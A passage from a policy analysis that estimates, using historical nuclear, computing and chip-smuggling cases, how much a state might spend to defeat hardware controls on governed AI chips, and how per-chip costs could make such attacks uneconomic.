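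He examined the history of 21 centrifuge programmes, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and concluded that existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped them (MIT News' *3 Questions*). He therefore wants governments to address the reasons countries seek nuclear weapons. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that American nuclear specialists have argued since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and doubts that one article will settle the argument.

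Programmes that relied on imports support the case for controls. France's cancellation stopped Pakistan's plutonium plant, and tighter rules on inverters forced Khan's buyers to look for new suppliers. Libya ordered a complete centrifuge plant from Khan's network in the 1990s. It gave up the project in 2003, after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for the plant, and had never run one. Iran got centrifuge designs from the same network in 1987 and did not announce its first enriched uranium until 2006, but those 19 years include mismanagement and political pauses as well as any delay the controls caused.

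The $20 million price should also be treated with caution. Kahuta cost at least $150 million, or about $430 million in 2014 prices, which is more than 20 times as much. Kahuta was a bigger plant, and Khan had copied European designs that needed better materials than Kemp's simple machine. Still, if Pakistan, Libya and Iran could have built something adequate at home so cheaply, it is unclear why they all shopped abroad. They may not have known that the simple machine would be enough, or they may have lacked a few people who could make it work, which is harder to assess than whether they had the materials.

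Kemp is probably right that controls can't permanently stop a determined state, but this is compatible with their costing it years. If a state could buy its way to a plant in B years under free trade, and build one without imports in H years, then

longest delay that controls can cause = H − B

because beyond that point the state does better to build its own. Kemp's argument implies that H is fairly short for centrifuges. For the most advanced lithography machines H is clearly long, since China's prototype still relied on salvaged and second-hand foreign parts. Evidence about one technology therefore says little about how well controls will work on another.

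### Smuggled AI chips

For AI chips, unlike in the Cold War cases, we can compare prices for the same product on both sides of the barrier. The Financial Times investigation of Nvidia smuggling, published in July 2025, reported that buyers paid 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $489,000) for a server with eight B200 chips, then among Nvidia's best. That was roughly 50 per cent more than similar servers cost in the United States at the time.

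Estimates of the number of chips smuggled are much less precise. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At an assumed list price of $25,000 per chip and the 50 per cent premium of July 2025, buyers of 140,000 chips would have paid $1.75 billion above list price in a year. For 10,000 chips, the extra would be $125 million.

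Court cases confirm that smugglers move large shipments of chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The $160 million is the value of the hardware, so it doesn't show the premium buyers paid over the normal price. Court cases also leave out smugglers who weren't caught.

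A 50 per cent premium is small compared with the cost of East Germany's chips. It suggests that smuggling AI chips in mid-2025 was not very hard and that several sellers were competing. As in East Germany, the price leaves out the loss of the maker's support, since Nvidia says it does not service diverted products. The price is also for chips that work normally once they arrive.

The premium also depends on what buyers can get legally, which has changed repeatedly. The United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds, and a January 2026 rule set conditions for licences. If Nvidia raised its price enough to keep the same revenue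 per chip, buyers would pay a third more. A Chinese firm with a licence would then have little reason to pay a smuggler 50 per cent extra for an H200. Smugglers could still charge a premium to firms without a licence, or for better chips like the B200.

In 2025, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying H20 chips even after the US government allowed their sale, because it wanted them to use domestic chips. When both governments restrict trade, the buyer's own government causes part of the extra cost.

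### Premium and delay by case

The table lists the three forms of the denial premium separately. We don't know how much of each lag or total duration in the table denial caused.

| Case | Extra price for the same good | Cost of a substitute | Time lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Unknown | Very roughly the cost of the American programme | Unknown |
| Soviet bloc mainframes, 1967–80 | Unknown | Machines priced at 2.8 to 5 times IBM's | About three years behind plan |
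| Pakistan's centrifuges, 1975–86 | Reportedly well above market, but no matched prices | Unknown | Unknown; the programme took seven to ten years in all |
| East Germany's memory chips, 1977–89 | Above the world price, by an unknown amount | About 15 times the international average for a 256-kilobit chip, late 1980s | Four years behind in components, 1989 |
| China's EUV lithography, to late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | At least seven years behind ASML's first commercial chips |
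| AI chips in China | About 50 per cent for a B200 server, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

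## Are these projects a fair sample of what states will spend?

The five main projects show what a determined government may be willing to spend. They are much weaker evidence of what governments usually spend, or of what they get for the money. Historians have written at length about the Manhattan Project because it was enormous and it worked. Governments that spent heavily and got nothing, or that stopped after considering the likely cost, attract less attention.

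Hymans's *Botching the Bomb* (2012), an essay adapted from his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, gives a fuller list for nuclear weapons, with 17 countries that started dedicated projects. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, after about 17 years on average. Iran's project was still undecided when he wrote. About six in ten of the countries on the list therefore got a bomb, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union and Pakistan all succeeded.

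This bias matters less for estimating an attacker's budget than one might expect. A government doesn't know whether a project will work when it starts, so a failed project shows how much it was willing to spend just as well as a successful one does. But the famous cases make money look more effective than it is.

### Two costly failures

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a half-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, then committed to building a bomb, and his scientists turned to enriching uranium. They relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used at Y-12, and started from unclassified Manhattan Project data.

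Estimates of the cost of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme differ by a factor of five to ten. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), put the value of its equipment and personnel at $5 billion to $10 billion. Both had taken part in the UN inspections that uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Hymans puts the cost at $1 billion.

The lower figure is hard to believe. Davis and Kay report that Iraq lost $750 million in hard currency when Israel bombed Osirak. They also report that the main enrichment site, at Tarmiya, was going to cost $2 billion to $3 billion, and that Iraq was building a duplicate elsewhere. However, their total is a valuation rather than a sum from Iraqi accounts, and it may be too high if the inspectors priced Iraqi labour and buildings at Western rates.

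Iraq's output in the 1980s was very roughly $50 billion a year at the official exchange rate, so its project took between 2 and 20 per cent of one year's output. The American, Pakistani and Chinese projects each took between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent. If the inspectors are even half right, the closeness of those three shares is an accident of which cases became famous, and some states will spend a much larger share.

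Iraq got almost nothing for this money. It declared about 1.3 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, at a cost of $750,000 to $7.5 million per gram. None of it was close to weapons grade. The main building at Tarmiya had room for 70 separators, but only eight were running when the war began.

It is less clear that the project would have failed if the war hadn't stopped it. Jafar Dhia Jafar, its scientific head, later said that Iraq had been about three years from a bomb (Fox News' *Book*). Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one.

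Libya spent far less and achieved even less. A White House official quoted in Fox News' *Energy Dept. Displays Libyan Nuke Equipment* said that Libya paid A. Q. Khan's network at least $100 million for centrifuge equipment and a warhead design, but that the US government did not have a complete picture of the network's finances. The $100 million was about 0.3 per cent of a year's Libyan output, but it excludes the rest of the spending on a programme that lasted three decades.

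Libya's willingness to pay also changed over time. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reports that Khan offered centrifuges in 1984 and the Libyans declined because they lacked the people and the money. When Libyan intelligence agents approached him in 1997, the Libyans said they would pay whatever it cost, according to The Washington Times (2004). They ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, or about a million components by the estimate in Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. The centrifuges would have been enough for about three bombs a year, but Libya never put uranium into any machine. After it gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

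### A state that could have paid and stopped

Sweden could probably have built a bomb. By 1968, its nuclear programme could have produced weapons within a few years, according to Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010). Wennstrom adds that Sweden had plenty of uranium, several partly built reactors and an aircraft that could in theory have carried small nuclear weapons to Soviet-controlled Baltic ports.

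Swedish output in 1960 was about $14 billion a year. An analyst who assumed that Sweden would spend the same share of output on a nuclear bomb as the other projects did, 0.6 to 2.3 per cent, would have predicted a budget of roughly $80 million to $320 million. But Sweden never acquired a bomb, and in August 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

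Money was only one of the reasons Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme. Jonter also lists growing public opposition, American pressure, stronger international norms and a conflict between the goals of civilian nuclear power and a weapons programme. Wennstrom mentions the armed forces' worries about cost, the risk of a split in the Social Democratic party and an American promise of nuclear protection. If Swedish leaders believed that promise, they already had much of what a bomb would have given them for free.

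Even Hymans's list of 17 leaves out Sweden. He explains in a debate about his book that he counts states that "pursued" the bomb but not those that only "explored" it. The known costs therefore come from states that had already decided to go ahead.

Including states that didn't go ahead, such as Sweden, would lower the average, but the average can mislead. If one state in five spends $2 billion and the other four spend nothing, the average is $400 million. No state in this example spends that amount, and a defence that could withstand only a $400 million attack would fail against the one state that attacks. Sweden's example is therefore a good reason to doubt that every capable state will attack, but not to assume a smaller budget for one that does.

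### What was the money for?

A state that wants a bomb has to pay for reactors or enrichment plants whether or not anyone tries to stop it. Counting only acquisition cost gives much smaller figures:

| Project | Programme cost | Acquisition cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | $1.89 billion | Almost nothing |
| Soviet bomb | Very roughly the same as the American one | About $4 million for intelligence staff, at invented salaries |
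| Soviet bloc mainframes | $13.8 billion, by an unreliable forecast | $100 million to $200 million of expected Soviet imports |
| Pakistan's centrifuges | $150 million to $450 million | $60 million to $180 million, if 40 per cent went abroad, as planned for a later plant |
| Iraq's enrichment | $1 billion to $10 billion | Unknown |
| Libya's centrifuges | Unknown | At least $100 million |
| China's chip industry | $140 billion to $320 billion | Unknown |

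In cases where others tried to deny a state the technology and a cost figure exists, acquiring it cost between a few million dollars and about $200 million. In the money of the time, all of these amounts are below the $1 billion ceiling of OC5, RAND's top class of attacker. But $200 million from 1973 would be about $1.5 billion in today's prices.

These sums are too low to use as attacker budgets, because the buyers and thieves might have paid much more. The Americans spent about $144 million on Los Alamos and the separate research budget, so a perfect set of stolen plans could have saved up to that much in research. That is 36 times the roughly estimated cost of the spying. The plans would have been worth even more if Stalin also valued getting the bomb sooner or avoiding a failed route.

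China's chip funds are the hardest case because a chip industry is also worth having for commercial reasons. One way to isolate the effect of foreign controls is to count only the increase in the Big Fund after the United States extended its controls in 2022. Phase III raised 140 billion yuan more than Phase II, or about $19 billion. If the fund would have grown by 47 per cent without the new controls, as it had between the first two phases, the controls account for only 44 billion yuan of that increase, or about $6 billion. These estimates are crude, since earlier controls may have enlarged Phase II and the capital includes money that the fund hasn't spent, but both are far below the $100 billion that all three phases raised.

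Military projects can have civilian uses too. Jafar told inspectors that Iraq chose enrichment partly because it would give the country trained people and an industrial base. He had an obvious reason to say this, but it may still be partly true.

In Sweden, the estimated cost of a bomb depended on how costs were divided between the civilian and military programmes. *Swedish nuclear weapons program*, an encyclopaedia article, describes how planners revised the 1958 drafts of the weapons plans in 1959 and 1960, after civilian fuel plans had changed, to add a uranium facility, a heavy water reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. The estimated cost rose sharply, although making plutonium had not become any harder.

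Given this objection, the cases don't support the claim that states have spent billions to defeat a denial effort, except perhaps in China's case. They still show that states will spend billions on a capability that others want to deny them.

### Does management matter more than money?

Iraq spent between 2 and 67 times as much as Pakistan, depending on the estimates used, and did not get a bomb. Hymans argues that how a state treats its scientists matters more than how much it spends. He thinks projects do well when managers give scientists ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. States with strong professional bureaucracies tend to manage scientists this way. Where officials depend on a ruler's favour, the ruler tends to interfere and the staff learn to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

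His main example is Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who took control of Iraq's programme in 1987. Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but was afraid to admit it, so he said one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush the team produced an expensive rotor that cracked on its first test.

Hymans also rejects the usual explanations for why bomb projects slowed down after 1970. He argues that the NPT's controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. In his view, Israel's attack on Osirak made Saddam more determined to get a bomb. France succeeded with only lukewarm support from its leaders. China built a bomb despite famine, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed.

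The slowdown is probably not a coincidence. If success had nothing to do with when a project began, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes would be about 1 in 160. But this doesn't show that management caused the slowdown. Hymans seems to dismiss controls too quickly, since France cancelled Pakistan's plutonium plant in 1978, well before the 1990s.

Matthew Fuhrmann raises other objections in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). He points out that the United States ran the most efficient project, although it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. The Soviet Union came second, with the kind of regime that should have done badly. Fuhrmann thinks leaders' determination deserves more weight, because the speed of the American project is hard to explain without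 the war.

Gaurav Kampani notes that Saddam mostly left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they still made little progress. He puts more weight on Iraq's weak industry, its shortage of technical staff and Jafar's authoritarian management than on Saddam's interference. He also asks why the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

Hymans replied that institutions create strong tendencies but don't determine the outcome. In China, for example, General Nie Rongzhen protected his nuclear scientists from the interference common under Mao. This makes the theory more believable but less useful for prediction, because an outsider would have to know who is running a secret project and how well they can handle their superiors.

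Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, agrees that weak institutions were a large part of why the programmes failed, but doubts that the two rulers interfered very much, because she thinks they mostly didn't know what their scientists were doing. In Libya, scientists often failed to turn up for work, and technicians left equipment unopened because they feared that the unstable electricity supply would break it. She also disagrees with Hymans about Kamel's time in charge. She argues that the Iraqi programme began to make progress after its reorganisation, partly because Kamel bought equipment abroad, and that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait.

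These writers disagree about whether to blame rulers, managers or industry, but none thinks Iraq failed mainly for lack of money. We therefore can't predict from a budget alone whether a state will succeed. The same state may also be much better at one technology than another, as Iraq was with missiles. But this doesn't make well-run states less dangerous. Michael Chase concludes from the book that developed countries with working institutions would be the most likely to succeed, perhaps quickly.

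### Spending that the totals miss

Some errors make the known totals too low, most obviously the omission of secret spending. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Tuwaitha, the site of Iraq's early enrichment work, throughout the 1980s, but they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Iraq ordered large iron magnet parts from Europe in a rough form that wouldn't arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. Outsiders learned the scale of the project only after Iraq had lost a war and a defector had described the electromagnetic enrichment work. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear specialist, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that he was shocked by how long Libya's secret programme had lasted.

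Any sample can include only projects that a war, defector or confession has exposed. Total spending must therefore be at least as high as the known figures suggest. But the typical project could be cheaper than the known ones, because a small laboratory is easier to hide than Tarmiya, which had more than 100 one-megawatt transformers.

Intelligence services are another hidden cost. A state that already has agents abroad can assign them to a new target without adding their salaries to the project's budget. If the Soviet Union's 2,000 or so collectors of Western technology had each cost $30,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the total would have been $60 million a year. If a quarter of their work concerned computers, that would add $150 million over ten years and roughly double the acquisition cost of the mainframe programme. RAND's ceilings also leave out existing infrastructure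 of this kind, so a fair comparison with historical spending would either exclude it from both sides or add it to both.

Forced labour hides even more of a project's cost. *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* says the security ministry staffed a new uranium combine in Central Asia in 1945 with deported Crimean Tatars and prisoners, 2,295 of whom were working there by August. The Moscow Times says "millions of prisoners" worked on the nuclear project as a whole. That is hard to reconcile with Artemov's figures for the early 1950s, which total fewer than 600,000 workers of all kinds, unless it counts everyone who worked on the project over many years.

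Even the smaller workforce figures imply large labour costs. If the state had paid each of the 260,000 people in the ministry's construction arm a hypothetical wage of $2,500 a year, roughly what an American labourer might have earned, the bill would have been $650 million a year, about a third of the Manhattan Project's total cost.

The Soviet camps mostly supplied unskilled workers for construction, mining and logging, according to *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*. But the uranium combine also took geologists, chemists and mechanics from other camps. A state that conscripts its workers can therefore get skilled ones too, without paying them what they are worth.

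## What budget should the designer of a governed AI chip assume?

The designer of a governed AI chip should assume that a major power could spend about $10 billion to defeat its controls, on top of the price of the chips. A state that treats the job as a single intelligence operation might spend $1 billion. Both figures are judgements, because nobody has documented a state attack on such a chip. They matter less if the attacker can get the same computing power more cheaply in another way, because he then has no reason to spend his whole budget.

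### The cases side by side

The table gives costs in 2026 dollars, converted using American consumer prices. The share of output is a project's total cost divided by one year of the country's output at the time. The table includes Iraq and Libya because they spent heavily and failed.

| Case | Acquisition cost | Programme cost | Share of a year's output | Years taken | Confidence in the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
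| Manhattan Project | Almost nothing | $36 billion | 0.9% | 3 | High |
| Soviet bomb | $70 million, at invented salaries | Very roughly $36 billion | Unknown | 4 | Low |
| Soviet bloc mainframes | $0.75 billion to $1.5 billion of expected Soviet imports | $140 billion, by an unreliable forecast | Unknown | 6, to series production | Very low |
| Pakistan's centrifuges | $0.24 billion to $1.1 billion, if 40% went abroad | $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion | 0.6–1.9% | 7–10 | Low to medium |
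| China's chip industry | Unknown | $180 billion to $420 billion | 1.0–2.3% | 12 so far | Medium |
| Iraq's enrichment | Unknown | $3 billion to $28 billion | 2–20% | 10, without success | Low |
| Libya's centrifuges | At least $190 million | Unknown | 0.3%, for purchases only | 6, without success | Low |

Converting to today's money adds some uncertainty. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) also puts the Manhattan Project at roughly $36 billion in today's money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $34 billion now, although it counts spending through 1946. The Brookings total, which is in 1996 dollars, would be about $45 billion now. So the choice of price index can change the estimate by a third, even for the best-documented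 case.

### Three budget bands

Covert acquisition is the cheapest kind of effort. The known cases cost $70 million to $1.5 billion in today's money, and the states might have been willing to pay more.

Copying costs more than theft because the state also needs its own laboratories and factories. Apart from the mainframe forecast, the projects that started from foreign designs or published foreign methods cost between about $0.6 billion (the lowest estimate for Pakistan) and $36 billion (the Soviet bomb). Breaking a governed chip resembles copying more than theft, because the attackers would have to study samples, find a method that works and apply it to every chip they want to use. But they wouldn't need anything like a uranium plant, which accounted for most of the spending in the nuclear cases. A budget of $10 billion therefore seems high enough to cover a serious national project, without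 assuming one as large as the Soviet bomb project.

Building a national chip industry to catch up with other countries costs far more, at $180 billion to $420 billion in China's case. Very little of that money would help anyone defeat the controls on a foreign chip. The spending matters to the designer mainly because a state with good chips of its own has less reason to attack.

A major power could easily afford $10 billion. China's output is now roughly $20 trillion a year, so the attack would take 0.05 per cent of it, less than a tenth of the share that Pakistan spent on its centrifuges. A major power could also spend much more in peacetime. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Apollo moon programme took 0.4 per cent of American output in its peak year, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project”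 get?* that 0.4 per cent of American output is now about $122 billion a year. The same share of China's output would be about $80 billion.

However, those governments were paying for a bomb and a moon landing. A state that breaks a chip's controls gets only some more computing power, so the shares show how much it could afford to spend, not how much it would choose to spend.

Smaller states can spend less. A country with an output of $400 billion a year that spent the same share as Pakistan, 0.6 to 1.9 per cent, would spend between $2.4 billion and $7.6 billion. That is still above $1 billion, though such a country would probably find it harder to assemble the necessary specialists.

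An attacker may also spend far more than he first budgeted. The Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its original estimate of $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### How this compares with RAND's $1 billion

The larger totals in the table don't refute RAND's ceiling of $1 billion for an OC5 operation, because most of them include the cost of factories and the ceiling leaves out what the state has already built. Acquisition costs are the fairest comparison, and among these only the highest estimates for Pakistan and the Soviet computer imports exceed $1 billion. Each of those estimates covers many separate purchases over several years.

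RAND's $1 billion ceiling therefore looks reasonable for finding a method of attack, which is an operation in RAND's sense. It would be a mistake to apply it to a whole campaign against a large stock of chips, because altering 100,000 chips is closer to running a factory.

A state can also run many operations at once. If one of the top cyber powers ran 100 OC4 operations in a year at the limit of $10 million each, it would spend $1 billion on operations that are not its top priorities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put total spending on servers by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, at around $1.6 billion by early 2025. If one company will pay that much for hardware, a government that wants hardware for its whole AI industry could well pay more than $1 billion to make restricted chips usable.

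### From a budget to a cost per chip

A budget becomes useful to a designer once it is divided by the number of chips the attacker needs. Let F be the one-off cost of finding a method, m the further cost for each chip and n the number of chips. The attack costs F + nm, and a state with budget B can afford it if

F + nm ≤ B

But a state that can afford the attack may still have a better option. Let A be the cost of the cheapest other route to the same computing power by the same date. The state will prefer the attack only if F + nm is also below A. The highest cost per chip that the attacker will bear is therefore

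highest m = (the smaller of B and A, minus F) / n

Both sides of the comparison leave out the ordinary price of the governed chips, so A is the amount by which the cost of the other route exceeds that price.

Suppose first that there is no other route. An attacker with a budget of $10 billion and a one-off cost of $1 billion has $9 billion left for the chips, so he can pay $90,000 a chip for 100,000 chips or $9,000 a chip for a million. An attacker with a budget of $1 billion and a one-off cost of $0.5 billion can pay $5,000 a chip for 100,000 chips.

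The designer therefore has to decide how many working chips would be dangerous in the wrong hands. O'Gara and colleagues say that training the most advanced AI systems typically takes more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, so 100,000 is a reasonable minimum for a state that wants to compete. The most ambitious projects would need far more. Berg and Ho estimate that an American national project that pooled the country's AI hardware could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. An attacker who wanted that many governed chips could spend only about $370 on each from a $10 billion budget.

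A designer can make the attack more expensive by raising either F or m. For an attacker who needs 100,000 chips, raising m by $10,000 has the same effect as raising F by $1 billion. But a high m helps only if the attacker has to work on every chip. If he can reuse a software flaw almost for free, only F protects the chips. Updates can force him to find new methods, and if the chips go through k versions that each need one, the total cost becomes kF + nm.

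### When another route is cheaper

Instead of defeating a chip's controls, a state that wants restricted computing power can usually try to smuggle chips, rent computing abroad or use domestic chips. Of these, smuggling has the most reliable price estimate. At the 50 per cent premium buyers paid in July 2025, a B200 chip cost about $20,000 more in China than in America, where it cost about $40,000 including its share of the server, so 100,000 smuggled chips would cost $2 billion extra. An attacker who had spent $1 billion finding a way to defeat the controls would then pay at most $10,000 a chip to use it on 100,000 chips, even with a budget of $10 billion, because above that price smuggling would be cheaper.

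Those smuggled chips had no governance controls. Once all new chips have them, smugglers can offer only older chips without controls or new chips whose controls still need to be broken. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers are producing chips without controls in growing numbers, and that the supply of these chips will keep growing until the controls are ready. Smuggling should therefore remain a real alternative for some years, then become a worse one as those chips age.

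If renting a comparable chip costs $2 an hour more than owning one, the extra cost over three years of constant use would be about $53,000 a chip, or $5.3 billion for 100,000 chips. Licensing rules can block renting, although Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can spread the work over several providers or countries. A military customer might also refuse to run secret work on someone else's machines.

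If a domestic chip costs $20,000 and does 40 per cent of the work of a $40,000 foreign chip, the buyer would need two and a half domestic chips, for a total of $50,000, to replace each foreign one. The extra cost is $10,000 per foreign chip, or $1 billion for 100,000 of them. If finding a method for the attack also costs $1 billion, the attack isn't worth attempting even if altering each chip is free.

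| Chips needed | Budget (B) | Extra cost of the other route (A) | One-off cost (F) | Highest bearable cost per chip (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | $10 billion | No other route | $1 billion | $90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 billion | No other route | $1 billion | $9,000 |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | No other route | $0.5 billion | $5,000 |
| 100,000 | $10 billion | $5.3 billion (renting) | $1 billion | $43,000 |
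| 100,000 | $10 billion | $2 billion (smuggling) | $1 billion | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion (domestic chips) | $1 billion | $0 |

The state would choose the cheapest route it could use, but a route often can't supply enough chips. CNAS's median estimate was that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, so a buyer who wanted a million more within a year might not find them at any price. China's most advanced chip factories are also close to full capacity, so a low price for the domestic chips already on sale is weak evidence of what the next 100,000 would cost.

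The alternatives to an attack should improve over time, partly because of the controls. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation. If that is right, strong controls make an attack more attractive at first, because they close the other routes, but less attractive later as the rival's domestic chips improve.

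### Could a state alter thousands of chips one by one?

Ansari sorts attackers on chip controls into three tiers. The lowest tier is companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They mostly look for weaknesses in software, and he thinks existing techniques can in principle stop them. The middle tier is well-resourced groups outside government, which can physically attack some chips but not at industrial scale. The top tier is states, which have specialised laboratories that can examine and modify a chip's circuits.

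He argues that such work doesn't scale even for states, because "individually editing or probing thousands of chips is economically implausible", but he gives no cost for it. If "thousands" means 5,000, the claim doesn't follow from a state's budget. A state with $10 billion could pay $1 billion for the method and still spend $1.8 million on each chip. A state with $1 billion could pay half of it for the method and still spend $100,000 on each chip.

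It is also not unusual for a state to do precise work on thousands of objects. Pakistan, a poor country, had made 14,000 centrifuges by the time its enrichment plant started up. The whole programme cost between $43,000 and $200,000 per centrifuge in today's money.

O'Gara and colleagues mention November 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. This is some evidence that work on individual devices can become routine, although converting the cards was much easier than altering the inside of a chip. They suggest that designers could make such modifications harder by pairing components, so that parts don't work in new combinations, or by using materials that are difficult to work with.

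A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what Ansari's claim depends on. Assume that each instrument costs $5 million and runs 6,000 hours a year, that each specialist works 2,000 hours a year for $200,000, and that the project pays for all its instruments.

| Time per chip | Chips | Deadline | Specialists | Instruments | Cost per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours | 100,000 | 1 year | 500 | 167 | $9,300 |
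| 100 hours | 100,000 | 1 year | 5,000 | 1,667 | $93,000 |
| 100 hours | 100,000 | 3 years | 1,667 | 556 | $38,000 |
| 10 hours | 1,000,000 | 1 year | 5,000 | 1,667 | $9,300 |

An attacker with $10 billion and no other route could spend up to $90,000 on each of 100,000 chips. That would easily cover 10 hours of work per chip, but 100 hours would cost slightly too much if he wanted them all within a year. Over three years he could afford 100 hours, because he could use the same instruments for longer. For a million chips the limit is $9,000 each, so even 10 hours would cost slightly too much. Ansari's claim is therefore plausible for very large numbers of chips or very slow work, but it isn't safe as a general assumption.

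For small numbers of chips, the state has a different reason not to attack. It could smuggle 5,000 chips for about $100 million above the normal price, a tenth of the assumed cost of finding a method. The attack makes sense only if the state needs enough chips to spread that cost and few enough to process within its budget. If each chip from the other route costs a extra, the attack is both affordable and the better option when

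F / (a − m) < n < (B − F) / m

With F at $1 billion, B at $10 billion, a at $20,000 and m at $9,300, n must be between about 93,000 and 970,000 chips. Raising m narrows this range from both ends. It disappears completely when

m = a × (1 − F/B)

which is $18,000 with these numbers. A chip that costs more than $18,000 to alter would then be safe from this kind of attack, however many the state wanted. The result hardly depends on the budget. If B were $30 billion instead of $10 billion, the necessary m would rise only from $18,000 to about $19,300. However, the formula assumes that the other route can supply any number of chips at the same extra cost. If it can't, a state that wants more chips than it can supply will be willing to pay more to alter them.

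The designer can also raise the cost by making failed attempts expensive. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that wipe their secrets or disable themselves when they detect tampering. If only a share y of the attacker's chips survive and each costs p to buy, the cost per usable chip beyond its purchase price is

effective m = (p + m) / y − p

If an attacker spends $9,300 on work per chip and loses one $40,000 chip in five, the effective cost is about $21,600. The losses would more than double the attacker's cost and take it past the $18,000 needed in the example.

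Ansari worries more about a state that tampers with the design, manufacture or packaging of the chips, since one successful operation could affect an entire production run. Such an attack has a substantial F and an m close to zero, so per-chip protection does nothing against it. The espionage cases make this a serious concern, because the Soviet Union obtained the design of the plutonium bomb for perhaps $70 million in today's money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts rated human intelligence threats, such as bribery and extortion, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. The designer's suppliers and staff therefore need protection that can withstand a well-funded intelligence service, even if the chip is very hard to alter.

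### What more money can't speed up

In the calculation above, money is the only limit on how many specialists and instruments a state can get, but in practice both may be scarce. Altering 100,000 chips in a year at 100 hours each would take 5,000 specialists, five times the workforce of an OC5 operation. An attacker with 1,000 specialists could alter 20,000 chips a year at that speed, or 200,000 at 10 hours each, however much money it had left.

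A state can train more people, but training takes time and occupies the experts it already has. If a state starts with 200 specialists and doubles the number each year, it gets 1,400 person-years of work over three years, enough for 280,000 chips at 10 hours each but only 28,000 at 100 hours each. A country with a chip industry has an advantage because its manufacturers already have people and instruments for finding faults in chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that the same methods help attackers.

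The Soviet bomb project shows that a state can remove ordinary limits. Its leaders did not cap spending, and they had factories compete on the same task. Artemov describes a contest between a Gorky artillery factory and a Leningrad engineering works to design machines for enriching uranium by diffusion. Gorky won the first round. The government then replaced the heads of the Leningrad design teams and rebuilt much of the plant, and Leningrad won the next round. Between 1946 and 1952 the project developed more than 40 designs and put 17 into production. The money and pressure helped, but the engineers still needed years of building and testing.

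Rewards can move existing experts to a new project, but they do little to increase the number of experts in the short run. *Премирование за научные работы по специальным заданиям правительства* ("Bonuses for scientific work on special government assignments") (Kozlov, 2024) describes how the Soviet government set aside about 16.5 million rubles for prizes after its first nuclear test in 1949. The leading scientists also received houses, cars and double pay.

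Berg and Ho describe a similar problem in AI development. They think an American national project could greatly speed up data centre construction, and point out that xAI built its Colossus cluster in about four months, when 16 months would have been impressive. But developers also have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and some of these have to be done one after another. An attacker who has to learn from each failed attempt before planning the next faces the same kind of delay.

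Delaying an attacker is especially useful to the designer because chips lose value quickly. Berg and Ho assume that the computing power a dollar buys will grow by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, computing power that cost $40,000 would cost about $18,000 three years later. If an attacker needs that long to break a chip, newer chips designed in his own country may do the same work for less.

Defenders need time too. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could harden the controls in 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a three-year public research programme costing around $30 million, which would produce a mature prototype for industry to develop further. This cost is 0.3 per cent of a $10 billion attacker budget. The two sums pay for different things, and a defender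 can spread the cost of a good design over millions of chips. But $30 million still seems unlikely to be enough to test a design thoroughly against an attacker with hundreds of times as much money.

### Do past projects understate the stakes?

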